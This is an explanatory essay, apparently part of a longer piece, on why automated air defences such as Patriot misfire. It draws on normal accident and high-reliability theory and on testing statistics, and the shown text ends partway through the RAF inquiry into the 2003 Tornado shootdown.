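# How complex autonomous systems fail under adversarial conditions, and what friendly-fire incidents with automated defences show

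## How an automated defence decides to fire, and the ways it can fail

An automated air defence is a weapon system that finds aircraft and missiles with radar, sorts the hostile from the harmless, and aims and fires at the hostile ones with little help from its crew. Armies use such systems to protect cities, bases and troops, and navies use them to protect ships. Like a household thermostat, they are autonomous systems, which carry out a task once switched on without a person directing each step.

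Automated defences exist because a missile can cover the last stretch to its target in less time than a crew needs to study the radar picture, ask headquarters and agree to shoot. Several missiles at once make the problem worse, so designers handed part of the decision to computers. The results have included some terrible mistakes. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18. Explaining such failures requires asking why nobody can fully predict what a complex system will do, what an opponent adds by jamming its radar or feeding it false signals, and what the recorded incidents show. It also requires asking how many of the documented failures an enemy provoked, and how many arose from the system, its crew and its surroundings while everyone merely expected an attack.

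### From SAGE to Patriot

The push towards automation came first from the kamikaze raids off Okinawa in 1945 and then from the prospect of an atomic air attack on the United States, according to *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. From the late 1950s the computers of SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, took in reports from radars around the edge of the continent and turned them into tracks. A track records one detected object's position, speed, course and assigned identity. SAGE then highlighted the defences within range, and its operators ordered one of them to attack. Later versions could send updates to the firing units with no person in between. The Navy began work on a smaller, related system for its ships in 1956.

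Safeguard, the first operational US defence against ballistic missiles, went much further during its brief deployment in the 1970s. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) reports that once someone gave approval, the computer ran the battle. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on air defence for more than 35 years by 2017. He thinks the design suited its job of intercepting the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space, where the tolerance for risk was very high.

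Patriot, which the Army first fielded in January 1984, has the different job of defending against aircraft and cruise missiles as well as ballistic missiles. It operates in lower air that friendly aircraft also use, where misidentification is much more likely. Yet a contractor's engineer told Hawley that the firing logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard. Hawley's early studies supported the view that this logic was too brittle for use against ordinary aircraft, meaning that it performed well in expected situations but failed abruptly outside them. The Army's first guidance told crews not to use the automatic mode.

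The Gulf War of 1991 changed that. Patriot crews had to shoot at Iraqi Scud missiles, and because a ballistic missile engagement is too fast and intricate to control manually, they switched to automatic. The Army was pleased with the outcome and, according to Hawley, came to trust the system more than it should have. The Navy had meanwhile introduced Aegis, which links a warship's radar to its missiles and also has an automatic mode, and the Phalanx, a radar-directed gun that fires at missiles in the last seconds before they strike.

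### One object through the firing chain

Soldiers use the terms "detect-to-engage sequence" and "kill chain" for the steps from first radar contact to impact. The steps below follow Patriot, the best-documented case, though the order varies between systems and some steps overlap. The hostile actions are possibilities inferred from how each step works, and listing them does not imply that opponents have used them.

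The defence's computer joins successive radar echoes into a track. This step can go wrong even when no enemy is present. Interference from other radars can produce a track where nothing is flying, which Hawley says happened before the loss of the F-18, and two aircraft in close formation can merge into one track. An opponent can cause errors more directly. Jamming drowns the signal in noise so that the receiver cannot use it, spoofing sends a false signal that the receiver accepts as real, and a decoy is an object or cloud of material meant to look like a target to a sensor.

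The system then classifies each track, deciding what kind of object it is by comparing it with criteria that people wrote beforehand. Patriot recognised hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, according to *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the UK Ministry of Defence's public summary of its inquiry into the lost Tornado. If the criteria are too narrow, the system can miss an unfamiliar missile, and if they are too wide, it can mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile. Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's emissions, were based on the many types available worldwide. The inquiry board thought the criteria should have been much tighter, given what Iraq was known to have. Because the criteria are fixed, an opponent can also study them and fly a course that falls outside them, which Paul Scharre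 calls behavioural hacking in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016).

The system also uses identification friend or foe (IFF), a coded radio query that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer. Despite the name, IFF can only identify friends. An aircraft that doesn't reply may be an enemy, but it may equally be a friendly aircraft with a dead transponder, or the battery may not have loaded the right codes. Coalition aircraft in Iraq used both an unencrypted mode and an encrypted one, and a transponder could fail without any warning in the cockpit. An enemy could jam the exchange so that a friendly aircraft goes unidentified, or try to imitate an unencrypted reply.

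In Patriot, a missing IFF reply was one of the characteristics that marked a track as a hostile missile, so IFF was not an independent check on classification. A single failed transponder could therefore remove an aircraft's proof that it was friendly and also contribute to its classification as a hostile missile.

Then the system ranks the tracks by urgency. An earlier error becomes more dangerous at this point, because a friendly jet that the computer has labelled a missile will appear on the screen as the most urgent threat if it is descending towards the battery. An attacker can exploit the ranking by sending so many objects, including cheap ones, that the system is slow to deal with the real threat. Analysts call this a saturation attack, and the need to counter such attacks is the main argument for automatic firing.

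The people who approve firing are supposed to add information the computer lacks, such as which friendly flights are due, where the safe corridors run, and what other units can see. They need time and communications to do this. The Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado had about one minute and a poor link to the rest of the force. An opponent can reduce the time available by attacking from close range, or cut the link.

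After launch, the crew can still abort the missile if they realise in time that something is wrong. The PAC-3, Patriot's newer missile, destroys its target by hitting it, and switches on its own seeker as it nears the place where the target should be. If the track was false, the seeker may find something else there. Hawley believes that the F-18 was shot down this way, by a missile that was searching for a ballistic missile that did not exist. For homing weapons that lock on only after launch, the US Department of Defense relies on procedures to make it likely that only the chosen target is in view when the seeker switches on. An enemy can defeat those procedures with decoys.

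### Who can stop the shot

Patriot has two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode, the system proposes a target and fires only if an operator approves. In automatic mode, it fires on qualifying targets unless an operator stops it, so it will fire if the crew hesitates.

Scharre, a former Pentagon official who worked on autonomous weapons policy, describes the same distinction in the common terms of loops and adds a third category. With a person in the loop, the machine performs a task and waits for approval before continuing. With a person on the loop, the machine continues by itself while someone watches and can intervene. With a person out of the loop, nobody can supervise or correct the machine while it works. Patriot's semi-automatic mode puts the operator in the loop, and its automatic mode puts the operator on the loop. CAPTOR, a deep-water mine that the US Navy fielded in 1979, is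 an example of a weapon with people out of the loop. It lay on the seabed, listened for submarines and released a torpedo at any that matched its target criteria. CNAS judges that the danger to bystanders was extremely low because friendly submarines knew where the minefields were and the mine did not target surface ships.

The person's place in the firing decision matters because it affects how long an error can continue. Scharre measures a system's damage potential by the harm it could do from when it starts to fail until someone corrects it. A weapon that needs approval for every shot may still destroy the wrong aircraft, but the crew has a chance to notice before the next launch. A weapon that fires by itself could, in the worst case, keep firing until its magazine is empty. Other units with the same software may well share the flaw.

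Human-on-the-loop supervision helps only if the supervisor can step in, and specialists disagree about whether they can. CNAS says that Patriot and Aegis can revert quickly to human control. Hawley, whose paper the same think tank published, describes Patriot's automatic mode as nearly all-or-nothing, with few points at which an operator can influence an engagement. He regards an automated system with a poorly trained crew as fully automated in practice. The two claims are compatible if CNAS is describing how quickly the system can be switched to human control and Hawley is describing how well a crew can intervene. Hawley had spent decades watching crews try to catch bad shots, and his claim is more relevant to whether they will succeed.

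The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". That includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override, so Patriot in automatic mode qualifies. Hawley reserves "autonomy" for systems that leave people no ability to intervene, and he calls the same mode "near-autonomous". The classification can also depend on how a weapon is used, not just on its hardware. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Just Security, 2026) gives the example of Anduril's Altius drone, which could reportedly fly a whole mission alone but which operators have used with a person making the final decision.

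These terms may soon change. A White House memorandum of 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive. The Pentagon had already revised its targeting doctrine that April, and the new version anticipates systems in which AI starts an action and a human monitors it, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions.

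In accident reports, "autonomous" can also mean operating without a direct link to headquarters, which causes confusion. The Ministry of Defence uses the word this way when it lists "autonomous Patriot battery operation" among the factors that contributed to the loss of the Tornado. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by a radio relay through a neighbouring battery. Whether a battery has a direct link is a separate question from whether a person approves each shot or the system fires automatically.

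### Wrong targets and their causes

Friendly fire, which official reports often call fratricide, is a mistaken attack on one's own or allied forces. The Department of Defense also uses a broader term, unintended engagement, for force used against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, including unacceptable collateral damage. Mistakenly shooting down an airliner is an unintended engagement but not friendly fire. The Department's definition is somewhat ambiguous, because a crew that fires on a mislabelled track did mean to hit that track. It makes sense only if intent refers to the real object, so that a crew that meant to destroy a missile but destroyed a Tornado jet did not intend to hit the jet.

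People make such errors too. CNAS cites an analysis of operations in Afghanistan in which mistaken identity accounted for about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused, and most of those mistakes were human. CNAS takes this as a reason to expect fewer wrong shots from better automation. The analysis is fair evidence of how often people err, but it does not show how a machine will behave in a situation its designers did not foresee.

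A wrong shot can have a simple cause. A part may break, such as a transponder that loses power, and a test of that part will find the fault. An operator may misread a correct display. Or a programmer may write code that doesn't do what they intended. Scharre gives an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per thousand lines of code, and 0.1 to 0.5 for the most rigorously tested software. Even at the lower rates, the F-35 fighter's software, which he reports has more than 20 million lines, would contain at least 2,000 to 10,000 errors.

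An emergent failure is harder to find because it comes from the interaction of parts, people and surroundings. Checking each part alone will not reveal it. Suppose an aircraft's transponder has failed. The classification rule treats silence as one sign of a missile, the approved route home has the aircraft descend towards a battery, and the battery's crew has learned to trust the screen. The rule works as written, the pilot keeps to the route and the crew follows its training. Only the transponder is broken, and on most days that would do no harm. The Tornado was shot down in roughly this way.

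Failures caused by unforeseen interactions with the environment are not always clearly distinct from ordinary programming errors. Scharre describes eight F-22 fighters whose onboard computers all shut down as they crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. He classes this as an unforeseen interaction, but it could also be called a bug, since nobody had thought to run a test simulating the crossing, which would presumably have exposed the problem.

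Any of these failures can happen with or without enemy action. The Department of Defense's definition of failure includes human error, malfunctions and coding errors alongside jamming, spoofing, decoys and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". The directive also requires testers to analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior", which is difficult because they have to look for something nobody has foreseen. Scharre argues that complex systems may behave predictably and safely in most conditions. But nobody can verify their behaviour in all conditions, so operators cannot be sure where a system will stop working.

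## Theory: why a complex system's behaviour cannot be fully predicted

The American sociologist Charles Perrow developed the best-known theory of emergent failure from an accident that involved no enemy, the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he tried to explain why plants with trained crews and many safety devices still come close to catastrophe. He concluded that some systems will produce accidents because of how their parts fit together, however careful the people who run them.

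### Normal accidents

The Three Mile Island accident began with a leaking seal. Moisture from the leak got into an unrelated system, which shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve in their line closed, and a repair tag for other equipment hid the light that would have shown this. The reactor shut itself down, but the core still gave off heat and the pressure rose. A relief valve opened to let off steam and then stuck open, and its indicator light also failed. All this took 13 seconds, according to Scharre, who follows Perrow's account. With some 2,000 alarms in the control room, the operators took eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and twenty minutes to find the open one. Some of their actions in the meantime were wrong, but they could not tell which instruments to trust. Perrow wrote that "the system caused the accident,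 not the operators," which *High reliability organizations* (2019), an essay on the debate he started, quotes as typical of his view.

Perrow traced such accidents to two properties. Interactive complexity means parts affect each other outside the sequence the designers intended, as when moisture from a seal stops a pump. On a simple production line, a fault shows up at the next station and is easy to locate. In a complex system, one component may serve several others, so a single fault produces several symptoms and the crew has to guess at the cause. Tight coupling means there is "no slack or buffer or give between two items", so one failure spreads to the next part too fast for anyone to intervene.

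A university is complex but loosely coupled, so when two departments book the same hall, people have days to sort it out. Systems that are both complex and tightly coupled are dangerous because operators need time to work out what is happening and don't have it. Perrow called the resulting accidents normal, meaning that they follow from the system's design, though they may be very rare. He also saw a dilemma in running such systems. Complexity requires decisions by people on the spot who understand the equipment, but tight coupling requires central control, because a small mishap can spread before people have time to consult each other.

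The usual remedy is redundancy, meaning spare parts or duplicate checks that take over when the first one fails. If two safeguards each fail once in a thousand uses, both fail together only once in a million, provided their failures are independent. The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan had 13 backup generators behind 30-foot flood walls. In 2011 an earthquake cut the plant off from the power grid and caused a tsunami more than 40 feet high, which disabled 12 of the 13 generators. Patriot's target classification and its identification friend or foe (IFF) check were dependent in a similar way, because the system treated a missing IFF reply as evidence that the target was a missile.

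Backups also add parts that can interact, and they change how people behave. NASA's managers launched the space shuttle Challenger in cold weather in 1986 partly because they trusted a second O-ring to seal the joint if the first failed, but the failure of the first led to the failure of the second. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) gives this example, and it rejects much of Perrow's theory but agrees with him about the limits of redundancy. Perrow concluded that for some systems trying harder would not be enough, and that society had to live with their risks, shut them down or redesign them radically.

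### Predictable up to a point

Scharre applied this argument to weapons and uses it to support his point that nobody can verify a complex system in every condition, even one that is usually predictable.

Testing cannot fully predict a complex system's behaviour because there are too many combinations of conditions to test. If a system's response depends on 40 yes-or-no conditions, such as whether a transponder has replied or a neighbouring radar is switched on, those conditions can combine in about 1.1 trillion ways. A computer running a million tests a second would get through them in under 13 days, but with 60 conditions it would need more than 36,000 years. A real air defence has far more than 60, and many of them, such as speed and altitude, can take a range of values. The US Air Force's chief scientist reported in 2015 that autonomy software has "simply too many possible states" for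 anyone to test each one.

Testers can skip most combinations of conditions if they know which conditions don't affect each other. Sixty yes-or-no conditions that fall into six independent groups of ten need only 6,144 tests. The number of interactions therefore matters more than the size of the system, and designers can make a system easier to check by keeping its parts separate. This works only if testers are right about which parts are separate. At Three Mile Island, a seal and the cooling pumps were supposed to be unrelated, but they turned out to be connected.

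Making a system more sophisticated doesn't make it easier to predict. A simple weapon such as a mine is easy to understand but useful in few situations. A more capable system can handle more situations, so it may fail less often, but its users find it harder to tell which situations it can't handle. Machine learning adds to this problem because the software derives its behaviour from examples, leaving no written rules to inspect. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), noted that engineers could not at that time formally prove how such systems would behave. They could only observe them in a range of scenarios, which gives much weaker assurance.

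### Rare failures and many encounters

A system with a very small chance of failing in any one encounter is still likely to fail at least once if it has enough encounters. If each of *n* independent encounters has a chance *p* of going wrong, the expected number of failures is *np*, and the chance of no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For example, if an air defence has two million independent encounters with friendly aircraft, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong, the expected number of failures is two and the chance of at least one is about 86%.

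The one-in-a-million rate is an illustration, since nobody has measured the true rate for any air defence, but two million observations is a realistic number. During the invasion of Iraq, the coalition had 60 Patriot batteries in the field and flew 41,000 sorties. If every battery had observed every sortie once, there would have been 2.46 million observations. Few batteries can have observed nearly all the flights, though some aircraft will have passed the same battery repeatedly. Scharre reports that the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, put the possible observations "in the millions".

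Testers would need about three million trials without a failure to show in advance, with the usual 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below one in a million. A system with a true failure rate of one in a million or worse would have at most a one-in-twenty chance of completing that many trials without a failure. If one failure occurred, testers would need about 4.7 million trials in total. At one trial a minute, day and night, three million trials would take more than five and a half years.

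Flying three million test sorties past a missile battery is impractical, and even a thousand would be expensive. A thousand trials without a failure would still be compatible with a failure rate as high as three in a thousand, which would produce about 6,000 failures in two million encounters. They would have only a 0.1% chance of exposing a one-in-a-million fault. Simulation can provide enough trials, but it includes only the conditions its programmers thought of, and the failures at issue are the ones nobody thought of. Carmakers have the same problem, although they can test in the real environment far more easily. By 2016 Google's self-driving cars had covered more than two million kilometres on real roads, and the company said it needed considerably more testing before it could put them into production.

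The calculation also assumes that one failure doesn't make another more likely, which can be false for units that run the same software. Suppose failures come in batches of ten, because ten units with the same flaw meet the same condition. The average is still two failures in two million encounters, but the chance of any failure in those encounters is only 18%. With batches of a hundred, it falls to 2%. A force could therefore go through several wars without a failure even though its equipment has a flaw that would make much of it fail at once.

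### What an opponent adds

A military system faces adversaries who want it to fail, whereas everyone at a nuclear plant wants it to run safely. Scharre lists six ways in which adversaries add to the risk: incomplete information, a faster pace, unforeseen interactions between the two sides' systems, hacking, spoofing and behavioural hacking.

Incomplete information and haste can arise without any hostile act. On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles and reported a malfunction. His superiors could have telephoned Washington, but they would have had no reason to believe the answer and only minutes to decide. Fear of an attack made the sensor error dangerous,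 although the Americans had done nothing that night.

Hostile systems may also interact in ways that cause a failure neither side intended. Each side hides its software from the other, so nobody can test the two together before they meet. Scharre's example is the stock market crash of May 2010, in which competing trading programs made a fall in prices worse. Regulators later tightened the rules that halt trading after a sudden fall, but war has no equivalent regulator that could stop the fighting.

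Hacking, spoofing and behavioural hacking require an opponent to act. A hacker takes control of the machine or alters it, as two researchers did in 2015 when they remotely operated the steering, brakes and transmission of cars on the road. Behavioural hacking leaves the software intact and exploits its predictability, for example by flying a course that the defence's criteria miss. Operators want a predictable weapon for safety, but UNIDIR points out that a commander may not want it to be too predictable, because the enemy could then counter it more easily.

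A failure rate measured in ordinary traffic may not hold against an opponent who can choose what the system encounters. The rate is an average that combines how often each kind of situation occurs with how likely the system is to fail in it. If a defence handles everything correctly except one combination of speed, height and signal, which occurs once in a million ordinary encounters, its failure rate is one in a million. A test of three million ordinary encounters has a 95% chance of including the bad case at least once. An opponent who learns of the weakness can produce that combination on every flight. The system will then fail every time, although its code is unchanged and the test result is still correct for ordinary traffic. If the failure depends on a signal that no innocent aircraft would ever send, no number of ordinary trials would reveal it.

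The opponent faces the same vast number of combinations as the testers, but he needs to find only one that works, and he can learn from captured equipment or from how the defence reacts to his probes. He also has to be able to produce the situation physically, and an aircraft cannot fly like a ballistic missile. Once he has used the trick, the defenders may change their settings. His first aim is presumably to get his own missile through. Making a battery shoot at its own side is harder, because a friendly aircraft has to be in the right place at the right time. An opponent therefore doesn't make friendly fire certain, but he does make any failure rate measured in peacetime a poor guide to what will happen when he is trying to defeat the system.

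### How much harm before someone steps in

Risk depends on damage potential as well as the chance of failure. Scharre illustrates this with four weapons that attack radars. All could use the same seeker and so have the same fault, mistaking a friendly radar for a hostile one. The HARM, a missile that a pilot launches at a known or likely radar, flies for about four and a half minutes. The Harpy, a drone that searches for radars and crashes into them, can fly for more than two and a half hours, which gives it over thirty times as long to find a wrong target, but it has only one warhead. The other two weapons are hypothetical drones that carry several missiles and return to base. One needs a person's approval for each target, so a person can stop it after the first mistake. The other needs no approval and might roam for 8 to 24 hours, attacking one wrong target after another.

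The possible damage therefore depends on the size of the warhead, the time before someone corrects the fault, the rate of fire, the number of rounds and the area within reach. Scharre gives no formula, but the number of wrong shots cannot exceed the smallest of three quantities: the rate of fire multiplied by the time to correction, the rounds in the magazine, and the objects within range that trigger the fault. Supervision can reduce the number of wrong shots only if the supervisor intervenes before the magazine is empty. An imaginary launcher with 16 missiles that fires one every ten seconds would be empty after about two and a half minutes. A supervisor who intervenes after 30 seconds would limit the error to about three shots, while one who takes five minutes would prevent none.

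Launchers that run the same software are likely to have the same faults, and sixty such launchers hold 960 missiles. Scharre contrasts this with thousands of soldiers, who are very unlikely to all make the same mistake because people differ from one another. He may overstate the contrast, since crews who share their training and use identical screens can also make the same errors. Shared software also lets one patch fix the whole fleet, but an opponent who finds a flaw in one launcher has found it in all of them and can wait to exploit it until it will do the most harm.

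A faulty weapon can hinder its own side without firing. John Borrie, a researcher at UNIDIR, compared an armed machine that no longer obeys commands to an accidental minefield, because friendly forces have to keep away from it.

### Organisations with good records

While Perrow was explaining why accidents happen, another group of researchers was asking why some dangerous organisations have so few. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Karl Weick and others studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and electricity grids. They found technical expertise, stable procedures, constant attention to small problems and a readiness to let experienced people on the spot take decisions, even against the rules. They argued that other organisations could become "highly reliable" by adopting the same habits. Scott Sagan, a political scientist, set their claims against Perrow's in *The Limits of Safety*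 (1993), and UNIDIR reproduces his comparison. Its main points are these:

| Issue | High-reliability theory | Normal accident theory |
|---|---|---|
| Safety as a goal | It comes first | It competes with other goals |
| Redundancy | Overlap can make a reliable system out of unreliable parts | It hides interactions and encourages risk-taking |
| Authority | People on the spot should decide | Complexity calls for local decisions, tight coupling for central ones |
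| Training | Constant practice and simulation keep reliability high | Nobody can train for what nobody has imagined |
| Learning | Organisations learn by trial and error | Faulty reports and denial of responsibility get in the way |

The historical record doesn't settle the dispute. Sagan collected alarming near misses in the handling of US nuclear weapons. A follower of Perrow would say luck prevented disaster, while a believer in high reliability would say the defences held every time. Leveson and colleagues complain that a plane crash seems to confirm Perrow's theory, while a falling crash rate seems to confirm high reliability theory.

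They also object to how the high-reliability researchers chose their cases. The researchers picked organisations with good safety records and looked for what they had in common, which cannot show that the shared habits caused the good records. The cases were also unusually favourable. Landing aircraft on a carrier had changed little in 75 years, and the researchers watched carriers in peacetime, when a captain could cancel flying in bad weather with little consequence, whereas in war the ship has to launch whatever the weather.

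In one of their examples, even the lowest-ranking sailor on an aircraft carrier can stop a landing. This works because stopping is nearly always safe. The aircraft can go round again through a mostly empty sky, so the sailor doesn't need to know the wider situation. An air defence crew has no equally safe choice. Holding fire could let a missile kill the people the battery is there to protect, and firing could kill a friendly pilot. Letting the crew decide therefore helps only if they have enough information to tell a missile from a friendly jet.

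UNIDIR adds that a crew's good habits may have little effect on a weapon that operates largely out of the crew's sight. A commander may even choose not to monitor it in order to keep radio silence. The high-reliability research is good evidence that organisations can reduce accident rates, but it comes mostly from places where no one was, in UNIDIR's phrase, "actively conspiring against success".

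### Accidents as a failure of control

*High reliability organizations* describes Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who studies software and safety, as more confident than Perrow that the same dangers can be managed. Leveson and colleagues accept that complexity makes systems harder to test and run, but they deny that it makes disaster inevitable for whole industries.

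Perrow classed nuclear weapons and aircraft among the complex, tightly coupled systems and put manufacturing at the safer end of his chart. Yet for more than 60 years no nuclear weapon detonated by accident, and airliners had a very low accident rate, while many oil refineries and chemical plants, which count as manufacturing, had high ones. The theory fits these cases poorly partly because Perrow considered only the likelihood of an accident and ignored the hazards in each system. A bakery and a refinery both transform materials, but the refinery has a much greater explosion hazard. He also defined complexity and coupling vaguely, and he admitted in a footnote that he might have inferred them from each industry's accident record, which would make the theory's predictions circular.

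Leveson and her colleagues argue that engineers choose how tightly a system's parts are coupled. Air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately loosened the coupling. They divided the sky into sectors, limited the contact between them, and kept aircraft far enough apart that a controller's mistake could be corrected in time. Leveson and her colleagues also distinguish reliability, which means that a part does what its specification requires, from safety, which means freedom from unacceptable losses. NASA's Mars Polar Lander crashed although every part worked as specified. When its legs unfolded during the descent, they produced a brief false signal, as expected. The software treated the signal as a landing and shut off the engines. Duplicating the legs or the computer would not have helped. Leveson sees safety as a property of the whole system, which designers have to control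 at that level by removing hazards, loosening connections and installing interlocks that block dangerous combinations.

This is a strong reply to the idea that accidents are inevitable, and it gives engineers something they can act on. It applies less well to air defence than to air traffic control. Commanders can keep friendly aircraft and missile batteries apart, which is the military version of separate sectors. But much of the slack in air traffic control is time, which an attacker reduces. The fast automatic modes of Patriot and Aegis are tightly coupled because their designers had to counter missiles that arrive within minutes. A defence that always waited for certainty would be safe for friendly pilots but useless against those missiles. Leveson and colleagues acknowledge that designers don't make every system loosely coupled, because a loosely coupled system may be too inefficient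 to do its job.

### Software that arrives finished

In *Machine Failing* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, criticises both schools for studying systems only after they enter service. By then, he argues, contractors and procurement officials have made most of the decisions that matter for safety. He cites a study of military aviation mishaps that put 70 to 90 percent of those decisions in the concept stage.

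The Pentagon has usually bought software by the "waterfall" method, in which officials fix the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the program, and soldiers try it only near the end. According to Ding, contractors therefore produce awkward displays, nobody discovers how crews will actually use the system, and changing the design costs too much by the time crews report a fault. His clearest example is from the last days of the Gulf War, when a Patriot battery failed to stop an Iraqi Scud that killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. Long continuous running, not Iraqi interference, had made the software's timing inaccurate. Specialists knew of the error and had written a patch, but they gave it low priority because they didn't expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it.

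Ding also has evidence against the high-reliability school's trust in people who work around the rules. In 2017 the US destroyer *John S. McCain* hit a tanker off Singapore and ten sailors died. The ship had a new touch-screen steering system, and the Navy had not consulted its own human-factors specialists while modernising it. Crews regularly switched off the touch screen. The captain did not understand some of the automatic functions and had become used to running the system in a backup mode that removed safeguards, which made the collision more likely.

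As a contrast, he describes Kessel Run, an Air Force unit that develops software in short cycles with the people who use it. Its planning tool handled 2,627 flights during the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021. When the tool began to falter under the load, the team installed fixes within 12 hours, using reports from people working on the airlift.

One success with a flight-planning tool is weak evidence for a claim about weapons, and Ding acknowledges that a mishap there would have had less serious consequences than in his other cases. His three main cases are all accidents, and he does not examine systems that went through the same waterfall process without trouble, so he cannot say how much the process raises the risk. He concedes that the loss of the F-18 in 2003 fits Perrow's theory best, because the false tracks would have been hard to discover during development, and he offers his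 account as a supplement to the other two. His remedy is also limited in war, because soldiers who try out software in peacetime can report confusing displays but not deceptions that an opponent has not yet tried.

### Whether "inevitable" means anything

Silvast and Kelman (2013) concluded in *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* that apparently no evidence could prove Perrow wrong. A normal accident may still happen however long a system has run without one. And whether an accident counts as normal depends on where the analyst draws the system's boundary. For example, the Tornado's silent transponder counts as an outside fault if the system is the Patriot battery alone, but as an interaction between the system's parts if the system includes the aircraft.

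They still want engineers to learn the theory. They say that even if it is a truism, society doesn't act as though it were true and keeps creating the conditions for its own disasters.

The mathematics only partly supports the claim that accidents are inevitable. If each encounter carries any chance of failure above zero, at least one failure becomes almost certain as encounters accumulate, but that is true of almost any machine. The risk of at least one failure in two million encounters is 86% if the failure rate is one in a million, and 0.2% if it is one in a billion. Accidents are "inevitable" at both rates, but a commander would treat the two rates very differently. A claim about rates can be shown to be wrong, and Perrow suggested testing his scheme on systems he had not used to construct it. Researchers could compare designs that differ in coupling but have similar hazards and exposure.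 They would need long records because tests cannot measure rates this low, and the records would have to come from war to show how the systems behave against an enemy.

Individual accidents can also help test these explanations, because each implies a different history. If Perrow is right, investigators should find faults that combined in a way no one had foreseen. If the high-reliability researchers are right, they should find a crew without the training or the freedom to catch the error. Ding's account implies that someone had known about the fault for years, and Leveson's implies that each part may have done exactly what its specification required. But the investigation records are biased because, as Ding notes, military officers usually staff boards of inquiry and tend to avoid implicating senior procurement officials. The Pentagon's 153-page report on the cruiser *Vincennes*, which shot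 down an Iranian airliner in 1988, refers to the captain more than 70 times and never mentions RCA, the company that developed the ship's Aegis system.

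## Accident reports: the Patriot missile system in Iraq, 2003

Within about ten days during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, and a US pilot fired on a Patriot radar that had locked on to his jet. The explanations above can be compared with these three events.

The public evidence is uneven. The Royal Air Force (RAF) held a board of inquiry into the loss of its Tornado, and the Ministry of Defence published a six-page summary. US Central Command, the headquarters that ran the war, released only short statements. The Defense Science Board (2005) published a summary of its study of Patriot's performance, but the full study is secret. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) draws on a study that Hawley led for the Army in 2004. MANPRINT is the Army's programme for fitting equipment to the soldiers who use it. For the 2004 study,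 Hawley's team read the inquiry boards' documents and interviewed people at Fort Bliss, then the home of Army air defence. Journalists filled some of the gaps, often from unnamed sources.

The batteries were assigned to stop ballistic missiles and had no orders to defend against aircraft, though they could fire at anti-radiation missiles in self-defence. Central Command said that no Iraqi aircraft took off during the war, and Philip Coyle, a former head of operational testing at the Pentagon, asked in an interview with United Press International (2003) why Patriots were targeting any aircraft at all. In both shootdowns the crews believed they were firing at a missile, so an order to leave aircraft alone would probably not have saved either plane.

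### The Tornado

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March, two Tornados were returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The second, ZG710, had just begun its descent and was at 17,938 feet. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when its screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight towards the battery. The crew sent an IFF query, received no answer and launched. Their missile hit ZG710, killing the pilot and navigator instantly.

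The RAF board named eight contributing factors, beginning with Patriot's broad criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles. The Tornado's flight path met those criteria when the aircraft started to descend. In the thesis *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, McCarthy (2013) suggests that the criteria were broad because the Army sends Patriot batteries worldwide.

ZG710's encrypted IFF had passed a test before engine start, and a British Rapier missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft reported no fault. Yet the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any query during the mission. It ruled out external damage and concluded that the navigator had not switched the equipment off. The most likely cause was a power supply failure that the crew didn't know about.

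The battery might still have identified the Tornado as friendly through the unencrypted IFF mode, but it had not loaded the codes. The board thought this made the accident more likely. If the power failure disabled both modes, however, the codes would have made no difference.

The battery was missing its communications equipment, so the crew lacked another check. The board thought a crew with a wider view of the airspace would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft whose transponder wasn't working. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional education, the other Tornado's IFF was working. With a link to headquarters, the crew might have learned that the supposed missile was one of two aircraft flying together.

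The rules of engagement allowed the crew to fire in self-defence once the system had classified the track as an anti-radiation missile. The board judged these rules too weak to protect a misclassified aircraft. According to The Cove, the battery was under an order called "weapons tight", which UPI explains as permission to fire only at targets that the system positively identifies as hostile. The system's mistaken classification of the aircraft met this condition.

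The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, according to the Ministry of Defence. If they had waited, the Tornado's flight path would have changed and the system would probably have reclassified it, but waiting would have been dangerous if the target had been a real missile. The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats and included little about Iraq's weapons or recognising false alarms.

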